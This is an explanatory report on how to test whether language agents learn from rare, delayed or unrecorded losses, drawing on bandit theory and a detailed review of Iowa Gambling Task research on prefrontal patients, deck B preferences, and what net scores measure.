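# Testing whether language agents learn from accumulating hidden losses in sequential decisions

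## What are hidden accumulating losses, and what counts as learning from them?

A hidden loss is a loss that single outcomes do not reveal, because it is rare, arrives late, or goes unrecorded. Anyone who repeats the same choice many times can miss such losses, since most steps bring a gain even while the total falls. Insurers and shopkeepers have long faced this problem, and language models now face it too, because users have begun to give them work that involves many linked decisions over days or weeks. Whether a model notices that it is losing and changes course while there is still money to save depends partly on statistics and partly on how closely its actions follow what it writes.

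An option can pay 100 on every draw and also cost 1,250 on one draw in ten. Nine draws in ten then end in a gain, but over ten draws the option brings in 1,000 and costs 1,250, a loss of 250. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (100 − 1,250) = −25 per draw. One deck in the Iowa Gambling Task, a card task from psychology, has these payoffs. Lin, Chiu and colleagues (2007), in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, print the order of its first ten cards, with the large loss on the ninth. A player who takes only that deck is 800 ahead after eight cards and 350 behind after nine. If the same order repeats, the balance climbs back to +550 on card 18, +300 on card 28 and +50 on card 38, and is never positive again after that.

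Another deck in the same task pays 50 per card and costs 250 on one card in ten, for an expected value of +25 per card. We call the two decks the 100 option and the 50 option. After eight cards without a loss, the 100 option has earned 800 and the 50 option 400, so the worse option looks better early on.

A language agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again. In *SOPBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well such agents follow set procedures, the model calls a tool at each step, and the call changes the state of the environment and returns an observation. When a language agent does the drawing, the call is "draw from the 100 option" and the observation, which is the agent's feedback, is usually "+100". *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the agent more formally as having a history of past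 observations, actions and rewards, and a policy that turns that history into a probability for each possible next action. An agent might choose the 100 option nine times in ten after eight gains, and perhaps six times in ten once the 1,250 loss enters the history.

Such a shift is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour that comes from what is in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training fixed). *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that get better at a new task as relevant information builds up in the context. In long tasks, it matters that the agent keeps the lesson only while the text remains in its context. If the line that reports the 1,250 loss is deleted, the agent's history again shows only gains. Improvement with a longer context is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks,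 since *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the improvement in the simplest setting to imitation of earlier attempts and little to the rewards.

Choosing between the two options without knowing their payoffs in advance is a bandit task. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines that look the same but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines the basic version as one where, after each round, the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. The learner therefore has to explore, which means choosing an option in order to learn about it, even though this may reduce its immediate reward. After eight draws at +100, one test draw of the 50 option appears to sacrifice 50, although in expectation it gains 50. The agent can't know this without making the test draw, and the early evidence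 makes that draw look least attractive when it would be most useful.

Regret measures what the wrong choices cost. It is the expected reward that an agent lost by not having chosen the best option. In Slivkins's notation, where $\mu^{*}$ is the expected value of the best option and $\mu(a_t)$ that of the option chosen in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t).$$

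Each draw from the 100 option adds 25 − (−25) = 50 to the regret, so an agent that draws from it 100 times has a regret of 5,000. Luck does not reduce regret, because the formula uses expected values. The agent that is 800 ahead after eight lucky draws already has a regret of 400.

### Rare, delayed and unrecorded losses

The loss in the card example is hidden because it is rare. If each draw had an independent one-in-ten chance of the 1,250 cost, instead of following a repeating order, about 35% of agents would get through their first ten draws without meeting it, and 12% would get through twenty. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, discuss a much rarer case, a vaccine side effect that strikes two children in 10,000. A physician would have to give 3,466 injections for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about 23,000 to be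 nearly certain of it.

An agent also learns little from meeting the loss once. The 100 option breaks even if the loss comes on 8% of draws, and it beats the 50 option if the loss comes on fewer than 6%. So the agent has to tell a rate of 10% from a rate of 6%, and a single loss in ten draws is compatible with both. Even after 100 independent draws, roughly one agent in five will have met seven losses or fewer and will be in profit. This limits what anyone can fairly demand, because an agent that still prefers the 100 option after fifteen draws may be reasoning well from a misleading sample. Agents can also make the opposite error. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, in which one very bad early outcome keeps a learner away from an option for good. An agent that loses 250 on its first draw from the 50 option and never returns will not collect the evidence that would correct its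 impression.

A delayed loss may be large, regular and fully visible to the agent, but it comes long after the decision that caused it. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) call the resulting difficulty the credit assignment problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates it with chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game and the final move alone cannot explain that reward. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the learner has to ignore all the irrelevant decisions in between, and most methods give more credit to what happened last.

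Recency can even lead an agent back to the worse option. Suppose each 1,250 bill in the example arrives thirty draws after the draw that incurred it. An agent takes the 100 option twenty times, incurs bills on draws 9 and 19, and then moves to the 50 option. The bills arrive on draws 39 and 49, while it is choosing the better option. If it blames its latest choices, it will return to the 100 option, which will then pay for thirty draws before any bill from these new choices arrives. Smoking is somewhat similar. Hertwig and Wulff point to an early stage in which nearly all smokers have the same reassuring experience, and the risk of death from lung cancer climbs steeply only decades later.

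The third kind of loss never enters the record. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning. Its log shows 100 units sold, though customers wanted 200. A buyer who forecasts from the log orders about 100 again, and the shelf empties again. In the stores studied, fewer than 2% of products were out of stock after the early-morning delivery and as many as 26% by eight in the evening, so sales late in the day understate demand most. The problem is almost invisible in weekly totals, because one day's empty shelf typically reduces the week's sales by only about 10%.

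More data of the same sort does not help with this, because ninety days of logs that all read 100 only make the wrong estimate look more secure. A second record or an experiment does help. An agent that reads both the sales log and the stock count can work out that, if stock reached zero, 100 is only a lower bound on demand. It can also order 200 once and see how many sell, which is exploration in the bandit sense. An agent can detect rare losses by keeping a running total for long enough, and delayed losses by recording who decided what and when. An agent that handles one kind of loss well may be unable to handle another, and real work tends to mix them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a wholesale business in which empty shelves leave no record of lost walk-in sales, and customers who receive short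 deliveries cut their orders weeks later.

### Noticing, attributing, stating and acting

When people say that an agent "learned" from a loss, they may mean that it noticed the loss, attributed the loss to its own choices, stated the better course, or took that course in time. An agent can do one of these without doing the next. An observer can check all four from the agent's text and choices, without assuming anything about what goes on inside the model.

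To notice a hidden accumulating loss, an agent has to recognize that the gains do not cover the loss, which requires adding up the results of many draws. Any agent that can read will register that a card cost 1,250, but it can report each result accurately without ever adding them up.

An agent that adds up its results and finds its balance falling can still blame bad luck, a change in the market, or the option it is using when the loss appears. Attribution here means correctly tracing a loss to the agent's own earlier decision. In the strawberry case, it is easy to blame something else because the log partly reflects what the buyer ordered, even though it looks like a record of what customers want.

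An agent that correctly attributes its losses to the 100 option may still not know what to do about them. It might keep drawing from that option and try to skip the draws on which a loss is due, but if losses fall at random, there is no schedule to follow. Or it might stop playing, if the rules allow that, which ends the losses but gives up the 25 per draw that the 50 option would have earned. To state the better course, the agent has to compare the options, which depends on having explored them.

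Then the agent has to act. A language agent generates both its statements and its actions as text. A sentence such as "I should switch to the 50 option" becomes part of the history and makes the switch more likely, but the history also contains eight lines of "+100", and nothing in the definition of a policy forces the next action to agree with the statement. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses the established term "knowing-doing gap" for a difference between the action an agent's own statements recommend and the action it takes. In a long task, this gap can also arise because the statement has dropped out of the context by the time of the next decision and so cannot influence it.

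"In time" also needs a numerical definition. Over 100 draws, an agent that moves from the 100 option to the 50 option after draw 20 finishes 1,500 ahead on average, one that moves after draw 50 breaks even, and one that moves after draw 90 finishes 2,000 behind. All three found the better option and stayed with it, so a test that scores only the last ten draws would rate them equally.

An agent can also end up with a good balance without noticing the losses. It may leave the 100 option because it switches between options for no particular reason, or because it prefers small stakes everywhere. Deb and Krishnan make the corresponding point about failure, that a final cost cannot show whether an agent misread its situation or read it correctly and did not act. Better records or better inference might fix a misreading, but they would do little for an agent that already has the right diagnosis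 in its notes.

A good verbal account of a risk may not predict a change in behaviour. This matters because, if it did, an examiner could learn a lot about an agent by asking it to explain the dangers of its task, which is far less work than running the task for ninety simulated days. Hertwig and Wulff distinguish learning about a risk from description, through warnings and statistics, from learning about it through experience, and in their account people who have both often give more weight to experience. A warning has less effect when it comes after a run of safe outcomes. A language model has absorbed an enormous amount of description, very likely including descriptions of this card task, so it may be able to explain the trap before it has drawn a card or received any feedback.

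Prediction is a fairly modest standard. It requires only that agents that give a correct account later choose differently from agents that don't, not that the account cause the switch. But an account that a model gives in every run cannot meet even that standard. If the loss in the example were 500 instead of 1,250, the 100 option would earn 50 per draw on average and be the better choice. An agent that gives the same warning about rare losses in both versions has shown that it knows such traps exist, but not that it can tell whether it is in one.

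## How does the Iowa Gambling Task work, and what did it first show?

The 100 option and the 50 option are two of the four decks in a card task that neurologists at the University of Iowa designed. Some of their patients kept making damaging decisions in daily life but passed the standard tests of intellect and memory, so the neurologists wanted a laboratory test that these patients would fail.

The patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. An early patient with a similar injury was Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose doctor reported in 1868 how an iron bar through the front of the head had changed his character. Early case studies of such damage describe blunted emotion, poor decisions and inappropriate social behaviour (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). The Iowa group's typical case was a man they called E.V.R. *Insensitivity to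 future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he often decided against his own interests and could not learn from his mistakes. Yet he had a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player has to work out a sorting rule and drop it when it changes without warning. When researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, his solutions were about as good as those of healthy people, so questions of this kind alone would not have revealed his impairment.

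Bechara (2003), in *Risky Business*, adds that such patients often deny having a problem or are unaware of it, and tend to take an immediate reward even when doing so risks later harm.

### The four decks and the score

A player sits in front of four identical-looking decks and receives a loan of $2,000 in play money. The experimenter explains that the player will make a long series of choices, one card at a time, and may switch decks at any time. The stated goal is to make as much profit on the loan as possible. The player does not know what any deck pays, when a penalty will come, or that the game stops after 100 cards. Every card brings a gain, and some also bring a penalty, which the experimenter announces only after the player turns the card. The penalties follow a fixed order within each deck.

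| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties per ten cards | Average penalty | Total penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $50 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | $250 | +$250 |

Deck B is the 100 option and deck D is the 50 option. Researchers call A and B the bad decks and C and D the good decks. Decks A and B lose the same amount over ten cards, but deck A's loss is much easier to see because half of its cards carry a penalty. Deck B's loss is hidden because its penalties are rare.

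The usual measure of performance is the net score, the number of cards from the good decks minus the number from the bad decks:

$$\text{net score} = (C + D) - (A + B).$$

Suppose a player's first twenty cards are four from deck A, eight from B, three from C and five from D. The net score is 8 good cards minus 12 bad ones, or −4. Each good card earns $25 on average and each bad card loses $25, so the expected result is 25 × (−4), a loss of $100. Regret over $T$ cards is 25 × ($T$ − net score), or $600 here. Neither regret nor the net score depends on luck, so eight lucky cards from deck B still score −8.

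A player who picks decks at random for 100 cards will score about zero, and roughly 95% of the time the score will be within 20 points of it. But someone who takes fifty bad cards and then fifty good ones also scores zero, despite having clearly learned something, so a total near zero does not prove that a player chose at random. For this reason, researchers usually report a score for each block of twenty cards as well as the total, according to *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies of people with brain injuries. The late learner's block scores would be −20, −20, 0, +20 and +20, while the random player's would all be near zero.

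Moore and colleagues also describe the computer version that clinics have used since 2007. Its instructions include the hint that some decks are better than others, which is absent from the instructions that Bechara and colleagues listed in 1994. Players who know that the decks differ have a reason to compare them from the start, so how fast people learn in one version is a poor guide to how fast they learn in the other.

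### The first comparison

Bechara and colleagues gave the task to 44 healthy people aged 20 to 79 and to seven patients, E.V.R. and six others like him. They chose patients who had both ventromedial damage and a record of abnormal decisions, so the study could show that the task detects this kind of patient, but not how often such damage leads to bad decisions. They also tested nine people with damage in other parts of the brain, several of whom had poor memories.

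The healthy players took more cards from the good decks, and the patients took more from the bad ones. The nine people with other brain injuries scored about the same as the healthy group, which suggested that brain damage in general did not explain the patients' choices. Age, sex and education made no significant difference within the groups.

At the start, everyone played similarly. Healthy players tried all four decks and went back repeatedly to A and B, probably because those decks paid more. As the game went on, they moved towards C and D and returned to the bad decks only occasionally. E.V.R. also tried every deck and took several cards from C and D, but then went back to A and B more often and more systematically. The other patients played much like E.V.R.

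After a large penalty, the patients avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players did, but returned to it after a few more cards. The lose-shift rate, or how often a player switches options straight after a loss, would therefore have made them look normal. They differed from healthy players in how soon the loss stopped affecting their choices. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) cites a later analysis by Julie Stout, who fitted a mathematical model of learning to patients' choices. She concluded that the most recent outcome influenced those choices more than the whole run of past outcomes did.

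Practice did not help the patients. E.V.R. took the test again after a month, a third time 24 hours later, and a fourth time after six months, and he played the same way each time. The other patients did not improve with repetition either, while five healthy people did. A player who uses deck B much at all will have drawn its penalty within the first 100 cards, so a lack of evidence can hardly explain why the patients still chose badly on a fourth attempt.

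Healthy players succeeded without calculating each deck's net result. The researchers asked a group with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and none of them could give the net gain or loss for each deck. In the researchers' view, players have to rely on a rough estimate of which decks are risky, much as people do in personal and social matters. This may not be true of language-model versions of the task, because a model with every result in its prompt has the information to calculate the totals.

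### Why the patients kept returning to the bad decks

Bechara and colleagues considered three possible explanations for the patients' choices: the patients were so attracted by rewards that later penalties could not outweigh them, penalties had little effect on them, or they were insensitive to all future consequences, good or bad. The original task cannot separate these explanations because each predicts a preference for decks A and B.

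So the researchers reversed the schedule, making the penalty immediate and the reward delayed. Players now had to accept the penalty to do well in the long run. A person unusually attracted by rewards should have pursued the delayed reward, and a person who hardly felt penalties should have readily accepted the immediate one. In results the group had not yet published in 1994, the immediate penalty influenced the patients more than the delayed reward did. The researchers concluded that immediate prospects, good or bad, controlled the patients' choices, and called this a "myopia" for the future.

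That label describes the behaviour without explaining it. The patients seemed able to imagine options and their outcomes as well as anyone else, so the researchers placed the defect "at the level of acting on such knowledge". They offered two explanations. A patient might picture a future loss but be unable to hold it in working memory long enough to reason about it. Or the picture might be stable but have no positive or negative value, so it would not influence the patient's choice. Early results favoured the second explanation, or a combination of the two.

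The idea of a missing value comes from the somatic ("of the body") marker hypothesis, which Antonio Damasio and colleagues proposed before the card task existed. The 2005 article quotes Damasio's definition of somatic markers as feelings that learning has connected to the predicted outcomes of particular situations. When a person considers a course of action, a negative marker acts as an "alarm bell" and a positive one as an incentive. The person may experience the marker as a gut feeling or may not be aware of it. Damasio also allows for an "as-if loop", in which the brain reproduces the feeling without a change in the body.

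In the card task, the process would begin when a player loses $1,250 on deck B and has an emotional reaction that is partly physical. The brain connects that reaction with deck B, so some of it returns when the player considers the deck again, and discourages the player from choosing it. This can happen even if the player hasn't worked out the deck's average and can't say what is wrong with it. The hypothesis predicts that a person with a damaged ventromedial cortex will still react to the loss itself, but that thinking about deck B will not bring the reaction back, so the patient may remember the penalty and still feel no reluctance to choose the deck.

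### Skin conductance and what players knew

The Iowa group could test this prediction by measuring how well the skin conducts electricity. Emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly, which increases conductance, and electrodes on the hand can detect the change within seconds. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports skin conductance for seven patients with prefrontal damage and twelve healthy people. Both groups responded after they turned a card and saw the result. After a number of cards, the healthy players also began to respond while they were still considering which deck to choose, but the patients never did.

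The following year the group added questions about what the players knew. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage played while the researchers recorded skin conductance, including in the five seconds before each choice. The experimenter stopped the game after the first twenty cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players to tell all they knew about what was going on in the game and how they felt about it. The researchers used the answers to divide each person's game into periods.

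| Period | Average starting card | What the player could report | Healthy players who reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-punishment | 1 | No penalty met yet | 10 of 10 |
| Pre-hunch | About 10 | No idea of what was happening in the game | 10 of 10 |
| Hunch | About 50 | A liking or dislike for certain decks, and an unsure guess about which were risky | 10 of 10 |
| Conceptual | About 80 | Which decks were good and bad, with certainty, and why | 7 of 10 |

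During the pre-hunch period, the healthy players began to show skin responses before risky choices and to prefer the good decks, though they said they had no idea what was going on. Both tendencies continued through the later periods. Three of the ten never reached the conceptual period, but they also showed the early skin responses and chose well.

None of the six patients voiced a hunch when the healthy players did, and none ever produced a skin response before a risky choice. Three of them still reached the conceptual period and correctly described which decks were good and which were bad, but they kept choosing from the bad ones.

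The researchers concluded that in healthy people "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does", and that without such biases, knowledge may not be enough to produce good choices. Tiago Maia and James McClelland, who questioned players more closely in 2004, dispute the first conclusion. In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues say that the hypothesis never depended on players being ignorant of the good strategy. Its central claim, they say, is that emotional signals help reasoning, whether or not the person is conscious of them. They give most weight to patients who had adequate knowledge but still made poor decisions, which they attribute to the missing emotional signals.

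This finding comes from only three patients, who had little time to act on what they knew. If they reached the conceptual period at about the same point as the healthy players, each had around twenty cards left, or perhaps sixty choices in total. The finding is consistent with the earlier retests, in which patients failed to improve over months, and with E.V.R.'s good answers to problems posed in words. In the terms used for language agents, these three patients had noticed the losses, traced them to the right decks and stated the better course, but did not take it.

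In the 1997 figures, being able to describe the decks correctly did not predict a person's choices within either the healthy group or the patient group. All the healthy players chose well and all the patients chose badly, whatever they could say about the decks. Across all sixteen people, seven of the ten who could eventually describe the decks correctly chose well, compared with three of the six who could not. This difference arises only because healthy players made up a larger share of those who could describe the decks.

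## What does the Iowa Gambling Task actually measure?

The Iowa group took a low net score as a sign that a person is insensitive to future consequences, and attributed this insensitivity to missing emotional signals. Other researchers have since challenged most of that interpretation, including the assumption that healthy people do well on the task. Their arguments also matter for language agents, because a model can get the same low score with the same cards. The score is of little use unless we know which weaknesses can produce it.

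### What players know, and when

The 1997 conclusion that healthy players choose well before they know why depends on players' answers to two open-ended questions. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, thought these questions were too vague. When answering them, players may hold back ideas that still seem tentative, and some people say less than others.

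They ran the task with 40 students and stopped the game at the same points as the Iowa group. Twenty students heard the original questions and twenty filled in a detailed questionnaire. It asked them to rate each deck, to estimate its average result, and to name the deck they would keep if they could use no other. It also asked for each deck's usual gain, the number of losses to expect in ten cards and the size of the average loss, from which the researchers calculated a second estimate:

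$$\text{calculated net} = \text{gain} - \frac{\text{losses in ten cards}}{10} \times \text{average loss}.$$

A player who says that deck B pays 100 per card and has one loss of 1,250 in every ten cards has given figures that imply the correct average of −25 per card, even if the player has never calculated it.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Deck B is well ahead after eight cards, so a player who picks it then is following the evidence, even though the choice counts as bad in the net score. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average results the player had seen so far.

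Each time the game stopped for questions, most of the twenty players identified one of their two best decks on every measure. More players could identify a good deck than chose from one. Nearly all of those who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Of the few exceptions, one seems to have picked cards at random, and another got the figures wrong but described the decks well enough to explain her choices. The students who heard the original questions reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997, so the sample was not unusual.

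In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues welcomed the finding but drew a different lesson from it. They argued that if players know the good strategy more reliably than they follow it, knowledge does not guarantee good choices, even in healthy people. They think emotion connects the two. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that exploration explains the gap more simply, since a player who believes that deck D is best, but is not certain, has good reason to try the others occasionally. The same problem affects any measure of the gap between what a language agent knows and what it does, because an agent that draws one card from a deck it has just called bad may be testing the deck rather than failing to act on what it knows.

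The two groups also disagreed about the skin responses. Bechara and colleagues argued that these began when players had at most a hunch, too early for knowledge to have caused them. In their own data, Maia and McClelland found that by card 50, at least 80% of players knew on every measure that the $50 decks were the good ones. The hunch period in the 1997 study began at about card 50 on average, and Maia and McClelland say there is no statistically significant evidence before then of stronger responses to the bad decks than to the good ones. They also cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who gave the good decks the more variable payoffs and found stronger skin responses before good choices. The responses may therefore reflect how much a card could win or lose, regardless of whether the deck is good or bad overall.

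Bechara and colleagues reasonably asked in reply why, if the bodily responses come from knowledge, patients who knew which decks were bad did not have them. Maia and McClelland had suggested that the injury could break the path from knowledge to bodily responses as well as the path from knowledge to action. That is possible, but neither group had tested it.

Maia and McClelland have the better case on timing. They concede that their study cannot show what caused the choices, because a player who can give an estimate when asked may not have been using one to choose. The questions may also have changed how people played. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, found average net scores of about 17 with the original questions and 27 with the questionnaire, and suggested that the questionnaire had drawn attention to deck B's losses. With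 twenty players in each group, the difference is not statistically significant, so this effect is unconfirmed. The concern is more serious for a language agent, because its answers stay in its prompt and can influence every later choice. An experimenter who wants to know what an agent understands should ask detailed questions in some runs and none in others.

### The order of the cards

Deck A, like deck B, has an early lead, and it does not put a player below zero until the tenth card. So the original order gives everyone a reason to like the bad decks and then requires them to drop that preference. Maia and McClelland proposed that the patients' real difficulty was perseveration, which means continuing with a formerly good option after it has stopped being the best.

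Some earlier evidence supported this. Rolls and colleagues showed two patterns, one at a time, on a touch screen to patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes. Touching one pattern earned a point and touching the other lost a point. When the experimenters switched which pattern earned the point, the patients could report the change but did not adjust what they touched.

*Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (Fellows and Farah, 2005) applied the idea to the card task by reordering the cards within each deck so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. According to Maia and McClelland, patients with ventromedial damage then performed about as well as healthy players. Fellows and Farah concluded that difficulty with reversal largely explains these patients' poor scores on the original task. It did not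 explain the poor scores of patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an upper and outer part of the frontal lobes that supports working memory.

Bechara and colleagues replied that reversal itself needs an emotional "stop" signal, so their hypothesis predicts a reversal deficit. They added that many of their patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and that the patients do leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it too soon. Maia and McClelland answered that the sorting test requires a different kind of change, from one feature of the cards to another (from colour to shape, say), and depends on a different part of the frontal lobes. They also argued that patients without somatic markers should have failed with the reordered decks too.

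That last argument is strong, but the reordered decks may be easier simply because the bad ones look bad from the start. If deck B's penalty came on the second card, the player would be down 1,050 after two cards and might avoid the deck from then on without comparing long-run averages. Success would then show that patients can avoid such a deck, but not that they can work out a deck's value from a mixed record.

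Maia and McClelland also pointed out that the task has no delayed losses. Each card's full result is known when the player turns it over. Even a player who cared only about the next card would do best to draw from a good deck, because that card has a higher expected value. The task therefore tests how players respond to rare losses and, in its original card order, reversal. A good score is not evidence that a player can deal with delayed losses, even though the Iowa group described its patients as blind to the future.

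### Long-run value or frequent wins

The net score counts choices from decks A and B together, which hides a large difference between them. Lin and colleagues tested the two decks separately in a 2007 study. Twenty-four people played with two copies of deck A and two of deck C, and another 24 played with two copies of deck B and two of deck D. In both games, the good deck (C or D) is worth $50 more per card on average.

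People with decks A and C began to favour C after about twenty cards, and 20 of the 24 finished ahead. People with decks B and D chose them equally often, and only three finished ahead. Everyone then played another 100 cards, knowing that the rules had not changed. In this second round, 21 people finished ahead with decks A and C, and seven with decks B and D. By then the people with decks B and D had drawn B's $1,250 penalty about eight times on average, but they still showed no preference for D.

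Lin and colleagues attribute this to how often each deck leaves a player worse off. Deck A does so on five cards in ten, and decks B and D on one. Deck C never does, because its $50 penalties cancel its $50 gains. Someone who dislikes frequent losses will avoid deck A and accept the other three. Dividing 100 cards evenly among B, C and D gives a net score of about +33 and requires no grasp of long-run value. In the studies of brain injury that Moore and colleagues collected, no healthy comparison group did better than that, with average total scores between −3.5 and 32.

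A still simpler rule does better than all of them. The player stays with a deck until a card costs more than it pays, then moves to another. On the original cards, this player never leaves deck C after reaching it. A player who goes from B to D to C draws nine bad cards and 91 good ones, for a net score of +82. A language model could follow this rule by looking only at the latest result, so a high score doesn't prove that it has added anything up.

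Many studies have found the same pattern. *The Prominent Deck B Phenomenon in Schizophrenia* lists six publications in which healthy people favoured deck B, including the review of healthy performance by Steingroever and colleagues. Chiu and colleagues cite a cross-cultural review, *Recollecting Cross-Cultural Evidences*, which counted 58 of 86 articles as fitting the view that players follow the frequency of wins and losses. Researchers in Taiwan designed another test, the Soochow Gambling Task, which sets frequency against value by making the bad decks win often and the good decks lose often. One bad deck, for example, pays 200 on four of every five cards and loses 1,050 on the other, for a net loss of 250. Over the usual 100 cards, healthy players mostly preferred the decks that won often.

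According to *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, the Iowa group's own 1994 results showed healthy players taking about as few cards from deck B as from deck A. But Bechara's 2007 manual for the clinical version concedes that healthy people can take nearly as many cards from deck B as impaired patients do. It therefore describes taking many cards from deck B as "less conclusive" than taking many from deck A, as quoted in *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2013). For college-age players, the manual's norms allow up to 38 cards from deck B but only 22 from deck A.

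The 2013 study also shows that healthy people learn about deck B if they get enough time. Seventy-two people played the clinical version three times in a row, 100 cards each time, and were told before each new run that the rules were the same. In the first run, loss frequency accounted for 39% of the variation in choices left after setting other factors aside, and long-run value for 1%. In the second run, each accounted for 29%. In the third, value accounted for 37% and frequency for 12%.

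The table gives the average number of cards per deck in several groups. We calculated the numbers for the three runs from the differences between decks that Lin and colleagues report.

| Players | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and McClelland, original questions | 14 | 27 | 31 | 28 | +17 |
| Maia and McClelland, detailed questionnaire | 15 | 22 | 31 | 33 | +27 |
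| Lin and colleagues (2013), first run | 19 | 31 | 23 | 28 | +2 |
| Lin and colleagues (2013), second run | 15 | 26 | 26 | 32 | +17 |
| Lin and colleagues (2013), third run | 14 | 22 | 31 | 33 | +29 |
| Hypothetical player who only avoids frequent losses | 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | +33 |

In the first run, which is the standard test, healthy people scored about as well as random choice would. Their scores rose from block to block, so they were learning something, but the test ended before most of the benefit appeared. The third run is hard to reconcile with Chiu and colleagues' suggestion that there is probably no such thing as a foresighted strategy under uncertainty. People seem to choose first by how often a deck wins or loses and later by its overall value, and a test of 100 cards ends partway through that shift.

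Moore and colleagues defend the task as a clinical instrument. If healthy people now do worse than the Iowa group once reported, recent studies should find smaller differences between healthy people and people with brain injuries, but they do not. This supports using the score to compare groups, though it does not show what the score measures, since people with injuries could be worse at avoiding frequent losses, at judging value, or at both.

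The relevant comparison for hidden losses is between decks B and D, which produce losses equally often and differ only in the size of the loss relative to the gain. An agent can get a respectable net score by avoiding deck A without ever learning to distinguish B from D.

### General reasoning ability

The Iowa group designed the task to detect a problem that intelligence tests miss, so a close relation between task scores and general ability would raise doubts about whether it does this. *The role of cognitive versus emotional intelligence in Iowa Gambling Task performance* (Webb, DelDonno and Killgore, 2014) compared both kinds of intelligence in the same people and found that task scores were more closely related to IQ than to measures of emotional intelligence.

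The design of the task makes it plausible that players rely on deliberate thought. Maia and McClelland note that players can take as long as they like, see every result as a number, and can keep rough track of each deck because it is regular enough. They proposed testing whether players need deliberate thought by giving them a second task that occupies working memory. If nonconscious signals are enough to guide the choices, the second task should not hurt their performance much.

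In *Disadvantageous Deck Selection in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Hawthorne and Pierce, 2015), some players had to monitor a series of numbers while choosing cards. Compared with players who could concentrate, they were less aware of how much each deck won or lost, paid more attention to how often it lost, and took more cards from deck B. People seem to pick up the frequency of losses with little effort, while the size of a rare loss takes attention. A person who is tired, distracted or slow with numbers could easily end up with deck B.

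Bechara and colleagues accept that the task needs working memory. They agree that patients with dorsolateral damage do badly on it, but say the reasons differ from those in ventromedial patients. Other evidence, including E.V.R.'s case, suggests that general ability is far from the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues report that the task correlates only weakly with standard tests of planning, working memory and similar abilities, and that average years of education did not predict scores in the studies they combined.

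Poor reasoning can produce a low score, but a player who reasons well can also score low. Before attributing a language model's low score to a weakness in learning from losses, researchers should check whether the model can tally the results. One way is to show it a finished record of 100 cards and ask for each deck's average. A model that fails this check has a more basic problem than the one the Iowa Gambling Task was designed to detect.

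### Reliability and specificity

A test of a lasting trait should give a person roughly the same score twice. For the original task, some studies find a correlation of only about 0.30 between one session and the next, which means the first score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the second. This is partly because the task is no longer new the second time, and some people have worked it out.

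In *Test-retest reliability of the play-or-pass version of the Iowa Gambling Task*, Haynes, Haines and colleagues (2024) had more success with a modified version in which the computer picks a deck on each turn and the player decides whether to play it or pass. This gives separate scores for accepting good decks and refusing bad ones. The original task combines the two, because every card taken from a good deck is also a card not taken from a bad one. Forty-nine students played once, and 39 played again about a month later. The correlation between sessions was 0.69 for the good decks and 0.49 for the bad ones.

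Those figures are better, though the sample is small and the plausible range for the bad decks runs from 0.22 to 0.67. On the second attempt, with the same cards in the same order, the students accepted the good decks more often (83% of the time, up from 77%) but the bad decks almost as often as before (63%, down from 66%).

Iowa Gambling Task scores may not reflect anything outside the game. Haynes and colleagues compared six measures from the task with 13 questionnaire scores for mood, anxiety and sensitivity to reward and punishment. Of the 78 correlations, four were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

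Low reliability is easier to deal with in a language model than in a person. An experimenter can start the model afresh as often as needed and average the results, whereas a person can do the task for the first time only once. Averaging makes the score more precise, but it doesn't show what a low score means, and the evidence from brain injury on that question is discouraging.

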